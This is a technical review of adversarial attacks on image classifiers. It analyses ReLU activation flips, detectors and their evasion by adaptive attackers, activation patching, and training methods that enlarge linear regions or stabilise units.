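To detect attacks, they instead trained a linear support vector machine on units from layer 17, the last ReLU layer. This classifier learns a separate weight for each unit, whereas the 2022 vote counts all units equally. They compared it with another linear support vector machine trained on the network's latent layer, the 2,048 real numbers from which ResNet-50 computes its class scores. The table gives both classifiers' accuracies for images from 100 randomly chosen classes.

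| Attack | 1,000 on/off states | 2,048 on/off states | 2,048 latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 93.5% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| PGD | 91.7% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| All four together | 95.9% | 97.9% | 94.2% |

On these images, 2,048 on and off states worked better than the same number of real values. However, the paper describes choosing the most informative units separately for the clean and attacked images, then joining the two sets of data. If the two lists of units differed, the same column would hold one unit for clean images and another for attacked ones. The classifier could then partly be telling the units apart, and nobody could apply it to a new image without already knowing whether it was attacked. The latent values needed no such selection, so their accuracies of 90–98% are safer evidence that attacks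 are detectable late in the network.

Five years before the ResNet-50 vote, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, had already built a detector on late ReLU layers. Their hypothesis was that attacks work by producing patterns there that natural images do not produce. They read layer fc7, a fully connected layer near the output of the ImageNet classifier VGG19, and a late layer of a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They reduced each unit's output to a code with two or four levels and scored the whole code c by

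f(c) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−‖c − c_i‖² / 2σ²) + b,

where the c_i are stored codes from training images, y_i records whether each one came from an attack, and the α_i and b are learned. For codes of zeros and ones, ‖c − c_i‖² is simply the Hamming distance. SafetyNet therefore compares an image's pattern with known patterns as a whole, and a small σ means that only very similar ones count.

Early and late layers may well reveal different effects of an attack. A unit in layer 2 responds to a small patch of the image and can react to the fine texture that FGSM adds, whether or not the class changes. A late unit is closer to the class scores and also receives whatever disturbance has built up in earlier layers. But the detectors differ in more than the layer they use, so we can't tell from their accuracies which layer is best. In one application, Lu and colleagues added detectors on two slightly earlier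 layers of VGG19, which slightly reduced the number of missed attacks.

SafetyNet had the most trouble detecting DeepFool, which stops almost as soon as the class changes. When an attack continued until the network was confident in the wrong class, the activation patterns became more abnormal and easier to detect. A detector that uses only on and off states cannot detect an attack that stays inside one linear region.

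### Attacks or merely unusual images

Jamil and colleagues (2022) did not establish whether their method detects attacks specifically or any image unlike the training data. They did not test it on random noise of the same size as the attacks, or on ordinary damage such as blur or compression. They also kept all 50,000 attacked images, whether or not the attack had fooled ResNet-50, so the vote learned to recognise altered images in general, including harmless ones.

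Some results from SafetyNet suggest that this is a real concern. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to determine whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene, then tested it on unusual kinds of images that were absent from the training data for both the classifier and the detectors. The table shows how often at least one of the two detectors, on layers fc6 and fc7, flagged an image as adversarial.

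| Images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Unaltered real scenes | 12.7% |
| Real scenes after an attack | 83.3% |
| Heavily compressed JPEGs | 82.2% |
| Images reduced and enlarged again | 63.4% |
| Computer-rendered scenes | 57.2% |

Heavy compression triggered the detectors about as often as an attack did. Lu and colleagues considered this desirable because a classifier is unreliable on unfamiliar images, but it means that a flag alone does not show that someone attacked the image.

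Gebhart and Schrater (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, did include noise in their study of small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They drew each network as a graph, with pixels and units as vertices, and weighted each connection by |w·h|, the size of its weight times the output of the unit it starts from. The graph therefore records how strongly each unit is on, not just whether it is on. They added the connections in order of strength, tracked how separate pieces formed and merged, and extracted a subgraph for each image. In one convolutional ReLU network, this subgraph averaged 1,825 vertices for clean MNIST digits, 3,433 after PGD and 3,387 when they added Gaussian noise until the network made a mistake, so its size did not distinguish an attack from noise.

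The growth in subgraph size may not reflect the hidden units either, because it also appeared in a purely linear network, which has no ReLUs to switch on or off. That network has 1,100 vertices, 784 of them pixels, and the average subgraph grew from 457 vertices for clean digits to all 1,100 after the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 643 vertices missing for clean digits are about 82% of the pixels, close to the share of an MNIST image that is black. A black pixel has the value zero, so all its connections have zero weight and it drops out of the graph. Any perturbation that makes the background slightly grey adds it back.

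Gebhart and Schrater also report that attacks lowered the average eigenvalue of the subgraph's Laplacian, from 0.82 to 0.46 for PGD in the convolutional network. They interpret this as fragmentation, but the average fell because the subgraph had more vertices. The average eigenvalue equals twice the total connection weight divided by the number of vertices. Multiplying it by the number of vertices gives roughly 1,500 for clean digits and 1,580 after PGD, so the total weight hardly changed.

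They got a more informative result by training a classifier on the connections in clean images' subgraphs and applying it to attacked MNIST images that the ReLU networks had all misclassified. The classifier recovered the correct class for between 60% and 90% of these images, depending on the attack and the network. Much of the original class's structure was evidently still present after the attack.

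### Attackers who know about the detector

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) distinguishes attackers with limited knowledge, who can see the classifier but don't know about the detector, from attackers with perfect knowledge of both. All the ResNet-50 results above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

Lu and colleagues attacked SafetyNet with full knowledge of the system. Its codes change in jumps and provide no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the jumps with smooth curves and widened σ. Depending on the attack, between 7% and 22% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images and between 13% and 45% of the ImageNet images fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. Rejecting images about which the classifier was unsure lowered the highest rates to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet, but also rejected up to 7% and 10% of clean images, respectively.

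They described the method as a form of gradient obfuscation and argued that the attacker's search problem is very hard. But failing to find a successful attack does not show that none exists. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Carlini and Wagner broke ten proposed detection methods by optimising attacks against the quantity each one measured. Athalye and co-authors later found that seven of nine published defences relied on obfuscated gradients and failed against attacks designed for them.

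Recent tests of detectors that read internal activations have given similar results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested several detectors for a ResNet-18 classifier, using PGD attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector being tested. One detector, a logistic classifier on the network's activations, was set to reject about 5% of clean images. It accepted 98.0% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, 98.6% on a set of house-number photographs and 100% on the STL-10 photographs.

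Their own detector is a second network trained on attacks aimed at it. It accepted 51% to 57% of such attacks, but about 95% on two of the three datasets when the attacker used an L2 budget instead. They used typical activation patterns of each class to make the training attacks harder to recognise. Detection improved slightly without these patterns, but without training on attacks, the detector accepted 99.8% of them on CIFAR-10.

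*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, looks more favourable. It combined features from four depths of a network and tested the detector against attacks that also tried to evade it. The detector gave a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 87.7% of the time, but at a fixed threshold it classified only about 71% of images correctly. All the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and an attacker who adjusted that balance might do better.

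*GraphRectify* also tested its detector on a new classifier. Without adaptation, the detector ranked attacked images above clean ones only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ResNet-50 vote depends even more on its network because it uses a list of individual units, and a retrained network would need a new list.

Neither 2026 paper tested an attack on a detector that uses only on and off states. Such a detector hides its gradient in the same way as SafetyNet. But each state depends on a pre-activation that changes continuously with the image, and an attacker with perfect knowledge can manipulate that pre-activation directly.

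## Which layers carry the attack

The ResNet-50 vote drew on units from both early and late layers, so it doesn't show where in the network an attack takes effect. We could look for the layers where most units flip, where the disturbance grows faster than random noise does, or where restoring the clean values brings back the correct class. These may be different layers. For example, thousands of units might flip early on with little effect on the class scores, while the decisive change happens in a late layer where hardly any units flip.

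### Splitting a layer's change

Let z and z′ be a layer's pre-activations for the clean and the attacked image, and let D and D′ be the diagonal matrices of its on and off states. The layer outputs Dz for the clean image and D′z′ for the attacked one. Adding and subtracting Dz′ splits the difference exactly:

D′z′ − Dz = D(z′ − z) + (D′ − D)z′.

The old-pattern term, D(z′ − z), is the change the layer would pass on if every unit stayed in the state it has on the clean input. The flipped-unit term, (D′ − D)z′, is zero for every unit that doesn't flip.

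When a unit flips, its pre-activation crosses zero, moving from z to z′, a shift of |z| + |z′|. Its flipped-unit term has size |z′|, which is at most that shift. If the clean pre-activation z is equally likely to take any value that the shift would carry across zero, the term averages half the shift.

| Unit | z | z′ | Old-pattern term | Flipped-unit term | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
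| A, stays on | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| B, turns off | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| C, turns on | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

For unit B, the old-pattern term overshoots because it is calculated as if the unit were still on, which would put the unit's output at −0.3. The flipped-unit term adds 0.3, bringing the output back to zero.

At the same flip rate of two thirds, the flips may or may not affect a unit's pre-activation in the next layer, depending on that unit's weights. If the unit weights A, B and C by 1, −1 and 1, the old-pattern terms raise its pre-activation by 0.8 and the flipped-unit terms cancel. If all three weights are 1, the old-pattern terms lower it by 0.2 and the flipped-unit terms raise it by 0.6, so the flips turn a decrease of 0.2 into an increase of 0.4.

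In the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, a random perturbation of length 1 flips about 57 units. The old-pattern term has a length of about 1.28 and the flipped-unit term has a length of about 0.11, so flips make up a small part of the change.

The split depends on which activation pattern we hold fixed. If we hold the attacked pattern fixed instead, the change is D′(z′ − z) + (D′ − D)z, and the flipped-unit terms are −0.2 for B and −0.1 for C. The clean pattern is the more natural reference because the attack starts from it. In a later layer, z′ − z already includes the effects of flips in earlier layers, so the old-pattern term includes them too.

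### Active features in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted how many features were active in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for clean and attacked images. These features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, so they are not ResNet18's own units. Each feature is a dictionary entry, and it is active when its coefficient is nonzero. The table gives average counts over 100,000 images of each kind.

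| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM / clean | PGD / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

(Gorton and Lewis corrected their chart of these ratios in September 2025, after a plotting bug had exaggerated the differences. The ratios above follow from their table of averages.)

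FGSM's excess is largest at the start of the network and almost gone by layer 4, while PGD's is largest at the end. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can better exploit disturbance that has built up in earlier layers. This is plausible because PGD, unlike FGSM, recomputes the gradient at each step.

However, these are net counts, in which opposite changes cancel, as they do in the ResNet-50 shares. FGSM's ratio of 1.02 in layer 4 reflects two extra active features, but all 126 original ones could have turned off and 128 others turned on. Layer 4 is the last stage before the class scores, so if FGSM changed the class, it must have changed that layer's output too.

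The counts also don't translate into flip rates. An autoencoder activates a feature when a weighted sum of the layer's outputs is large enough, so a new feature can activate without any unit flipping, and many units can flip without activating a new feature. If the autoencoders were trained only on ordinary images, they may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation, including one caused by noise, and the table doesn't include noise for comparison. It is also unclear what share of the dictionary 351 features represent, because Gorton and Lewis describe dictionaries eight times as wide as each layer but list the layer widths of ResNet-50.

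Finding out which features changed requires comparing the features active in each image before and after the attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a vision transformer on 10,000 images, with random noise as a control. The overlap is the number of features active in both versions of an image divided by the number active in either. The paper presents the results only as exploratory plots.

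The autoencoders' features retain most of what makes the attack work, though less reliably near the output. Replacing the activations of layer 2, 5 or 8 with the autoencoder's reconstruction still left at least 98% of the attacked images misclassified. In layer 11, the replacement corrected 11% of the attacked images but also made the transformer misclassify 14% of the clean ones.

### Features that share directions

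Gorton and Lewis counted features to test an explanation of adversarial examples based on superposition. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap. The price is interference. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, with each direction of length 1, reading off feature j gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i ≠ j.

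On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so the sum of their contributions stays small and a negative bias can suppress it. An attacker can slightly raise many overlapping features so that their contributions add up.

In their toy model, 100 input features pass through 20 hidden dimensions, and a layer of 100 ReLU units, one per feature, reconstructs them. Activating a new feature here therefore means turning on its unit. If the 100 directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the gradient of each unit's pre-activation with respect to the input has length √(100/20) ≈ 2.24, compared with 1 for perpendicular directions. An attacker can then turn on a unit kept off by its bias using a perturbation less than half as large.

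Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models on data of varying sparsity. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In an example they plot, the attack activated many interfering features in a normally trained model but few in an adversarially trained one. This is close to a flip count, but the network has only one ReLU layer.

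Stevinson and colleagues removed the ReLU altogether. Their toy classifier compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions and computes the class scores from there, with only linear steps. If W is the matrix that does the compression and w_c is the direction that reads out class c, the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class s towards class t is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

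PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts changed the prediction without also changing the true class. Without ReLUs, the whole change is an old-pattern term, so interference can cause errors without any activation flips.

With a ReLU added to each class score, PGD's perturbations still had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the formula, which ignores the ReLU, so the possibility of flips barely affected the best direction. But these ReLUs come after the compressed layer, where features interfere. In a deep network, flips can also change the signal before it reaches such a layer.

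Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers, just before the class scores, and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how a perturbation pushes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. They calculated the push from the slope at the clean image, which in a ReLU network is the change that the clean image's activation pattern would produce. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.80 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.33 with ten.

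This supports interference as a description of how attacks are structured, but it doesn't show which layers carry them, because the researchers chose where to put the narrow layer. Reducing interference in that layer also didn't make their CIFAR-10 transformers robust. Widening it from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but don't claim that it is necessary.

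### Growth compared with random noise

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues compared the effects of attacks and of Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers. For each layer, they computed a heatmap of the image areas that mattered most to the prediction and measured its cosine similarity with the heatmap for the clean image. Attacks changed the heatmaps more than noise did, most clearly in the eighth and eleventh convolutional layers.

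A layer's heatmap depends on gradients from later layers as well as on the layer's own activity, so it can change even if that activity doesn't. The attack is also unusual in that it searches for a misclassified image that strongly activates a chosen set of neurons, so some of the extra activity is there by design.

Renkhoff and colleagues also called a layer "compromised" if its heatmap deviated by more than the median deviation for noisy images. By this definition, noise compromises each layer half of the time. For attacked images, they report that the probability of a layer being compromised is about 40% at one attack strength and up to 80% at others. The 40% figure would mean the attack compromised the layer less often than noise did.

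Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured changes in the activity itself in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, using a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. For each channel, which is the set of units that apply the same filter across the image, they divided the change in output by the size of the clean output. Under PGD, the average ratio grew from one convolutional layer to the next. Under Gaussian noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped sharply and then rose again. Early layers seem to dampen much of the noise but not the attack. The noise came from a standard set of corrupted images and did not match the attacks in size, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

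Their measurements around individual ReLUs seem to show that switching greatly amplifies the attack. The table gives the average ratios for a PGD budget of two pixel levels.

| Convolutional layer | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.48 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 5.84 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 20.60 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 11.11 |

But a ReLU cannot enlarge a change. A unit that stays on passes its shift on unchanged, a unit that stays off outputs zero both times, and a unit that flips changes its output by |z| or |z′|, which is less than its full shift. The ratios jump because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the clean output in the denominator much smaller. If a channel is almost entirely off for the clean image, even a small change can produce a very large ratio.

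Which layers seem to carry the attack also depends on whether we measure the size of the disturbance or its effect on the direction of the activations. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports that in several image classifiers, the normalised size stays small through the convolutional layers and jumps in the final fully connected layer, so measuring size alone would place the attack at the end of the network. The effect on direction already grows in the convolutional layers.

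*A Few Large Shifts* uses harmless image transformations as the control and measures how much the mean squared change grows from each layer to the next. Over 12 combinations of dataset and network, this growth exceeded the limit set by the harmless transformations in at least one layer for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. For attacked images, the largest growth factor averaged 70% of the sum of all the growth factors. That share is not adjusted for layers that enlarge every change, harmless or not, so it is weaker evidence of a specific weak point than the comparison with harmless transformations.

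These measurements concern where the disturbance grows, and a layer can amplify a disturbance through its weights alone, without any of its units flipping.

### Restoring clean values

Activation patching tests which parts of a network cause an error. The researcher runs the network on the attacked image, replaces some activations with those from the clean image, and lets the later layers continue from there. If s is the score of the correct class minus that of the attacker's target, the effect of a patch is

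(s_patched − s_attacked) / (s_clean − s_attacked).

An effect of 1 restores the clean difference, and an effect of 0 changes nothing.

In the Stanford student report *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu patched one GoogLeNet channel at a time for 256 ImageNet images attacked with PGD. The best channel for each image had an effect of about 0.2, while the average channel in their detailed example had an effect of 0.002. The best channel was in layer 32 or later for 254 of the 256 images, and in the last 15 layers for 161. No single channel was best for all the images, which had 184 different best channels between them.

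An effect of 0.2 is usually too small to restore the correct class. For example, if the correct class leads by 10 on the clean image and trails by 10 after the attack, it still trails by 6 after the patch. Patching small groups of connected channels, mostly two or three, raised the average effect only to 0.26, but it restored the correct class in some cases.

Rathi and Yu conclude that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers. Their results don't establish this, because patching one channel at a time produces larger effects in layers where the damage is concentrated in a few channels. Suppose 64 early channels each carry an equal share of the damage and their effects add up. Patching one has an effect of less than 0.02, but patching all 64 fully restores the clean output. Patching every channel does this in any layer that the whole signal passes through,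 so patching entire layers can't show where the attack acts either. Comparing equal-sized groups of channels across layers would be more informative.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other reasons a patch can mislead. The clean value may not fit the corrupted values around it, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of many activations. What a patch shows also depends on its direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that putting clean values into a corrupted run finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run finds those that are necessary for it. Rathi and Yu tested only for sufficiency.

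Zhang and colleagues intervened more crudely, by scaling down the 10% of channels that attacks disturbed most. With these channels at 95% of their normal output, the network was slightly more robust than when they scaled down other channels, and about as accurate on clean images. At about 70%, it could no longer classify clean images, though it still could with other channels scaled down. To classify clean images, the network therefore needs the channels that attacks disturb most.

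### Holding the clean pattern fixed

Patching replaces a unit's whole output, so it removes the effects of flips and ordinary changes in value together. To isolate flips, we can run the attacked image through the network but multiply every pre-activation by its unit's state on the clean image, so that each layer outputs Dz′ instead of D′z′. If the error disappears, the attack depended on the flips.

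The network with two units shows the difference. Its class is the sign of f, which is positive for both clean inputs.

| Clean input | Attacked input | Flips | f after the attack | f with unit 2's clean output restored | f with the clean pattern fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | (0.82, 0.58) | none | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| (0.72, 0.63) | (0.78, 0.57) | unit 2 turns on | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

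Patching unit 2 corrects both errors, so it doesn't show that only one of them depends on a flip. Fixing the pattern corrects only that one.

Fixing the pattern in every layer takes no special software. The network then computes the linear function Kx + c of the clean image's region, so the slope at the clean image predicts the network's output exactly. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) derives this kind of prediction by replacing each layer with a linear approximation and passing the perturbation through the layers in order. It suggests adding higher-order terms for perturbations that don't change the linear approximation's output. The second attack in the table is one of these perturbations, but higher-order terms would not help in a ReLU network. All higher derivatives are zero inside a linear region, so they can't be used to predict that unit 2 is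 about to turn on.

We can locate the effect by fixing the pattern in one layer at a time and leaving the others free. Flips matter most in the layer whose fixed pattern best restores the correct class, even if other layers have more flips. However, a unit that should have turned off now passes on a negative value, as unit B would with −0.3. Later layers never receive such values in normal operation and may respond unexpectedly.

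Huang and colleagues' shortfall κ and drift ρ give a lower bound on how much flips contribute to the margin drop across the whole network. By definition, PGD lowers the margin by (1 − κ + ρ)L, where L is the largest drop that the clean slope allows within the budget. With the pattern fixed, no perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by more than L, so when the drift exceeds the shortfall in a ReLU network, flips must account for at least (ρ − κ)L of the drop. For example, with a shortfall of 0.2 and a drift of 0.5, flips account for at least 0.3L. Their true contribution is usually larger, because PGD moves away from the direction in which the clean slope gives a drop of L.

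## Training networks so that fewer units can flip

Fixing the clean pattern isolates the effect of flips in a trained network. Researchers can also train a network so that fewer of its units can flip. If flips cause the errors, such a network should be more robust to adversarial perturbations. Training one first requires a way to tell which units can flip.

### Proving that a unit cannot flip

Trying out attacks can show that a unit flips, but not that it can't, because an untried perturbation might still flip it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, instead compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's pre-activation that hold for every perturbation within the budget. A unit is then

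- always on if l is at least 0
- always off if u is at most 0
- undecided if l is negative and u is positive.

A unit is stable if it is always on or always off. An undecided unit may be able to flip, or its bounds may just be too loose to rule out a flip.

In the first layer, the bounds are exact. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can shift a unit's pre-activation by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Suppose the pre-activation is 0.05 and the absolute weights add up to 3. If ε is 0.01, the pre-activation stays in [0.02, 0.08], so the unit is stable. If ε is 0.02, the interval is [−0.01, 0.11], which includes zero, so the unit is undecided.

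The bounds become looser in later layers. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, assumes that every incoming unit can take its worst value at the same time, though possibly no single image produces all of these values. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input x between 0 and 1. The input feeds two units with pre-activations 2 + x and 2 − x, and a unit in the next layer adds their outputs. The sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic gives [3, 5]. An improved version treats both units as linear, because they are always on, and cancels x to get exactly 4. It can't do this for undecided units, so undecided units in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones.

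Weng and colleagues enclose each undecided unit between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The gap between the lines is −ul/(u − l). It is about 0.009 for the interval [−0.01, 0.11] and 0.03 for [−0.06, 0.06], and stable units have no gap. Later layers multiply these gaps by their weights and add them up. On MNIST, with 1,024 units per layer, the average perturbation size that Weng and colleagues could certify as harmless fell from 0.031 per pixel in a two-layer network to 0.022 in a three-layer one. The size at which the best attack succeeded rose from 0.129 to 0.148. For networks with 20 units per layer, they could also compute the exact distance to the decision boundary. The certified distance was 40% of the exact distance with two layers and 34% with three, while the attack's distance was 4% and 19% longer than the exact distance.

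An exact verifier avoids this looseness by branching, which means considering both states of each undecided unit separately. With k undecided units, there can be as many as 2^k cases. According to Weng and colleagues, checking a single input can take hours in a network with only 300 hidden units. They also prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest successful L1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units.

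Far more units can flip than do flip in an attack. In the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, a perturbation of length 1 in the right direction can shift any one pre-activation by about 1. The pre-activations are standard Gaussians, so about 6,800 units can flip under some perturbation of that length. The gradient step flips about 65. A training method could therefore make thousands of units stable with little effect on the flips in an actual attack.

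### Rewarding stable units

Xiao and colleagues wanted networks that an exact verifier could check quickly. For each unit, they added the following term to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is positive when both bounds have the same sign, so the term approaches −1 for a unit that is far from flipping and +1 for one whose interval extends far on both sides of zero. The term mainly rewards moving the whole interval away from zero. It barely changes when a unit becomes stable, going from −0.761 for the undecided interval [−0.01, 0.11] to −0.762 for the stable interval [0.02, 0.08], but it falls to −0.995 for [1, 2].

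They trained all their networks on PGD examples and introduced this term last, after several simpler steps. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1. Each row adds one step to the row above. The number of unstable units is the average number of units per test image that the verifier could not prove stable. Provable accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier proved, within a time limit, that no allowed perturbation causes an error.

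| Training | Unstable units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 1,518 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 505 | 99.0% | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| + removing tiny weights | 503 | 99.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 98.9% | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| + reward for stable units | 101 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% |

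(The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour per image instead of two minutes.)

The number of unstable units fell by a factor of 15, but accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Provable accuracy rose mainly because the verifier timed out on fewer images. The verifier also finds adversarial examples, which put an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. That accuracy was between 91.6% and 94.5% before the last step and between 94.3% and 94.4% after it, so the two networks may have been equally robust.

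The next table shows the effect of the last step alone in the other settings, with the value before it listed first.

| Dataset and budget | Unstable units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198, 108 | 98.4%, 98.1% | 93.1%, 93.1% | 86.5%, 89.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161, 102 | 97.8%, 97.3% | 91.6%, 92.1% | 78.0%, 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360, 234 | 64.6%, 61.1% | 51.6%, 49.9% | 45.5%, 45.9% |
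| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666, 54 | 50.7%, 40.5% | 31.3%, 26.8% | 7.1%, 20.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks with fewer unstable units were less accurate on clean images and under PGD attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units than their method leaves.

PGD can overestimate robustness in these networks. In the final MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 92.1% of the images survived PGD, but the verifier showed that at most 81.7% were robust. At ε = 0.1, PGD and the verifier agreed to within a percentage point, so the finding that robustness barely changed at that ε is much more reliable.

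### Moving region boundaries away from the data

Xiao and colleagues reward stability over a chosen budget. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein instead penalise a training image when either d_R, its distance to the nearest region boundary, or d_D, its distance to the decision boundary of the local linear function, is too short. The penalty is

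max(0, 1 − d_R/γ_R) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where d_D is negative for a misclassified image and each γ is a target distance beyond which the corresponding term is zero. For example, set both targets to 0.1 in the small network with two units. The input (0.80, 0.60) has a penalty of 0.29 + 0.80, mostly because it is close to the decision boundary. The penalty for (0.72, 0.63) is 0.93 + 0, all of it because unit 2 is about to flip. In practice, they begin by penalising several of the nearest boundaries at once, which speeds up training, and gradually reduce the number.

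Whenever d_D is no larger than d_R, the nearest adversarial example requires no flips. The table shows how often this held on the test images in fully connected networks with one hidden layer.

| Dataset | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% |

Almost no images met the condition in the convolutional networks, with or without the penalty. These figures are lower limits, since an image can fail the condition and still need no flip.

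In the traffic-sign network, the nearest adversarial example to nearly every test image lies in the image's own linear region, so reaching it flips no units. This stability makes the attack problem almost linear, but the network still has adversarial examples, at an average L2 distance of 0.69.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein also trained networks with only the d_D term, which shows what the region term adds. Each cell gives the average decision distance they could certify, followed by the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. The true average lies between the two.

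| Dataset and hidden layers | Both terms | Decision-boundary term only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69, 1.69 | 0.35, 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48, 1.48 | 0.20, 1.62 |
| Fashion MNIST, 1 | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.31, 1.30 |
| Fashion MNIST, 10 | 0.68, 1.18 | 0.13, 1.15 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.48, 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.12, 0.48 |

The region term raised the certified distance in every network. On traffic signs, the distances certified with both terms exceed those at which the attack succeeded without the region term, so the term also made these networks more robust. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the distances certified with both terms don't exceed the attack distances without the region term, and in two of the four networks the attack needed a smaller perturbation with both terms. Larger regions made robustness easier to prove on these two datasets but didn't clearly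 increase it.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a convolutional network trained with the full penalty alone had a clean accuracy of 65.4% and a robust accuracy between 39.0% and 42.5%. Adversarial training alone gave a clean accuracy of 73.0%, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 47.5%. Using both gave a clean accuracy of 64.6% and a robust accuracy between 45.8% and 52.1%. A normally trained network reached 75.4% on clean images and at most 9.0% under attack.

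Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, enlarged linear regions for a different purpose. Many explanations of a network's predictions rely on its gradient, and they wanted the gradient to stay the same over a larger area. The distance to a unit's region boundary is |z|/‖∇z‖, which is difficult to optimise directly, so they split it into two parts and penalised the average over all units of

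‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|),

where C sets the balance between them. The first part shrinks the unit's gradient and the second pushes its pre-activation away from zero.

In a four-layer network trained on MNIST, the median L2 distance from a test image to the nearest region boundary rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092, while the reported accuracy stayed at 98%. With stronger settings, the distance rose to 0.0297, about 50 times the original, and accuracy fell to 97%. The gain was much smaller in an 18-layer residual network trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, where the median difference between the gradient at a test image and the gradient at random nearby points fell by only about 6%.

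Lee and colleagues distinguish a stable gradient from robustness. A gradient that is both stable and large helps an attacker. Large linear regions can also be compatible with misclassification. In their MNIST network with 97% accuracy, similar-looking digits such as 1s and 7s sometimes fell in the same region. Regions are convex, so if the network classifies such a pair correctly, the class changes somewhere on the straight line between them without any unit flipping.

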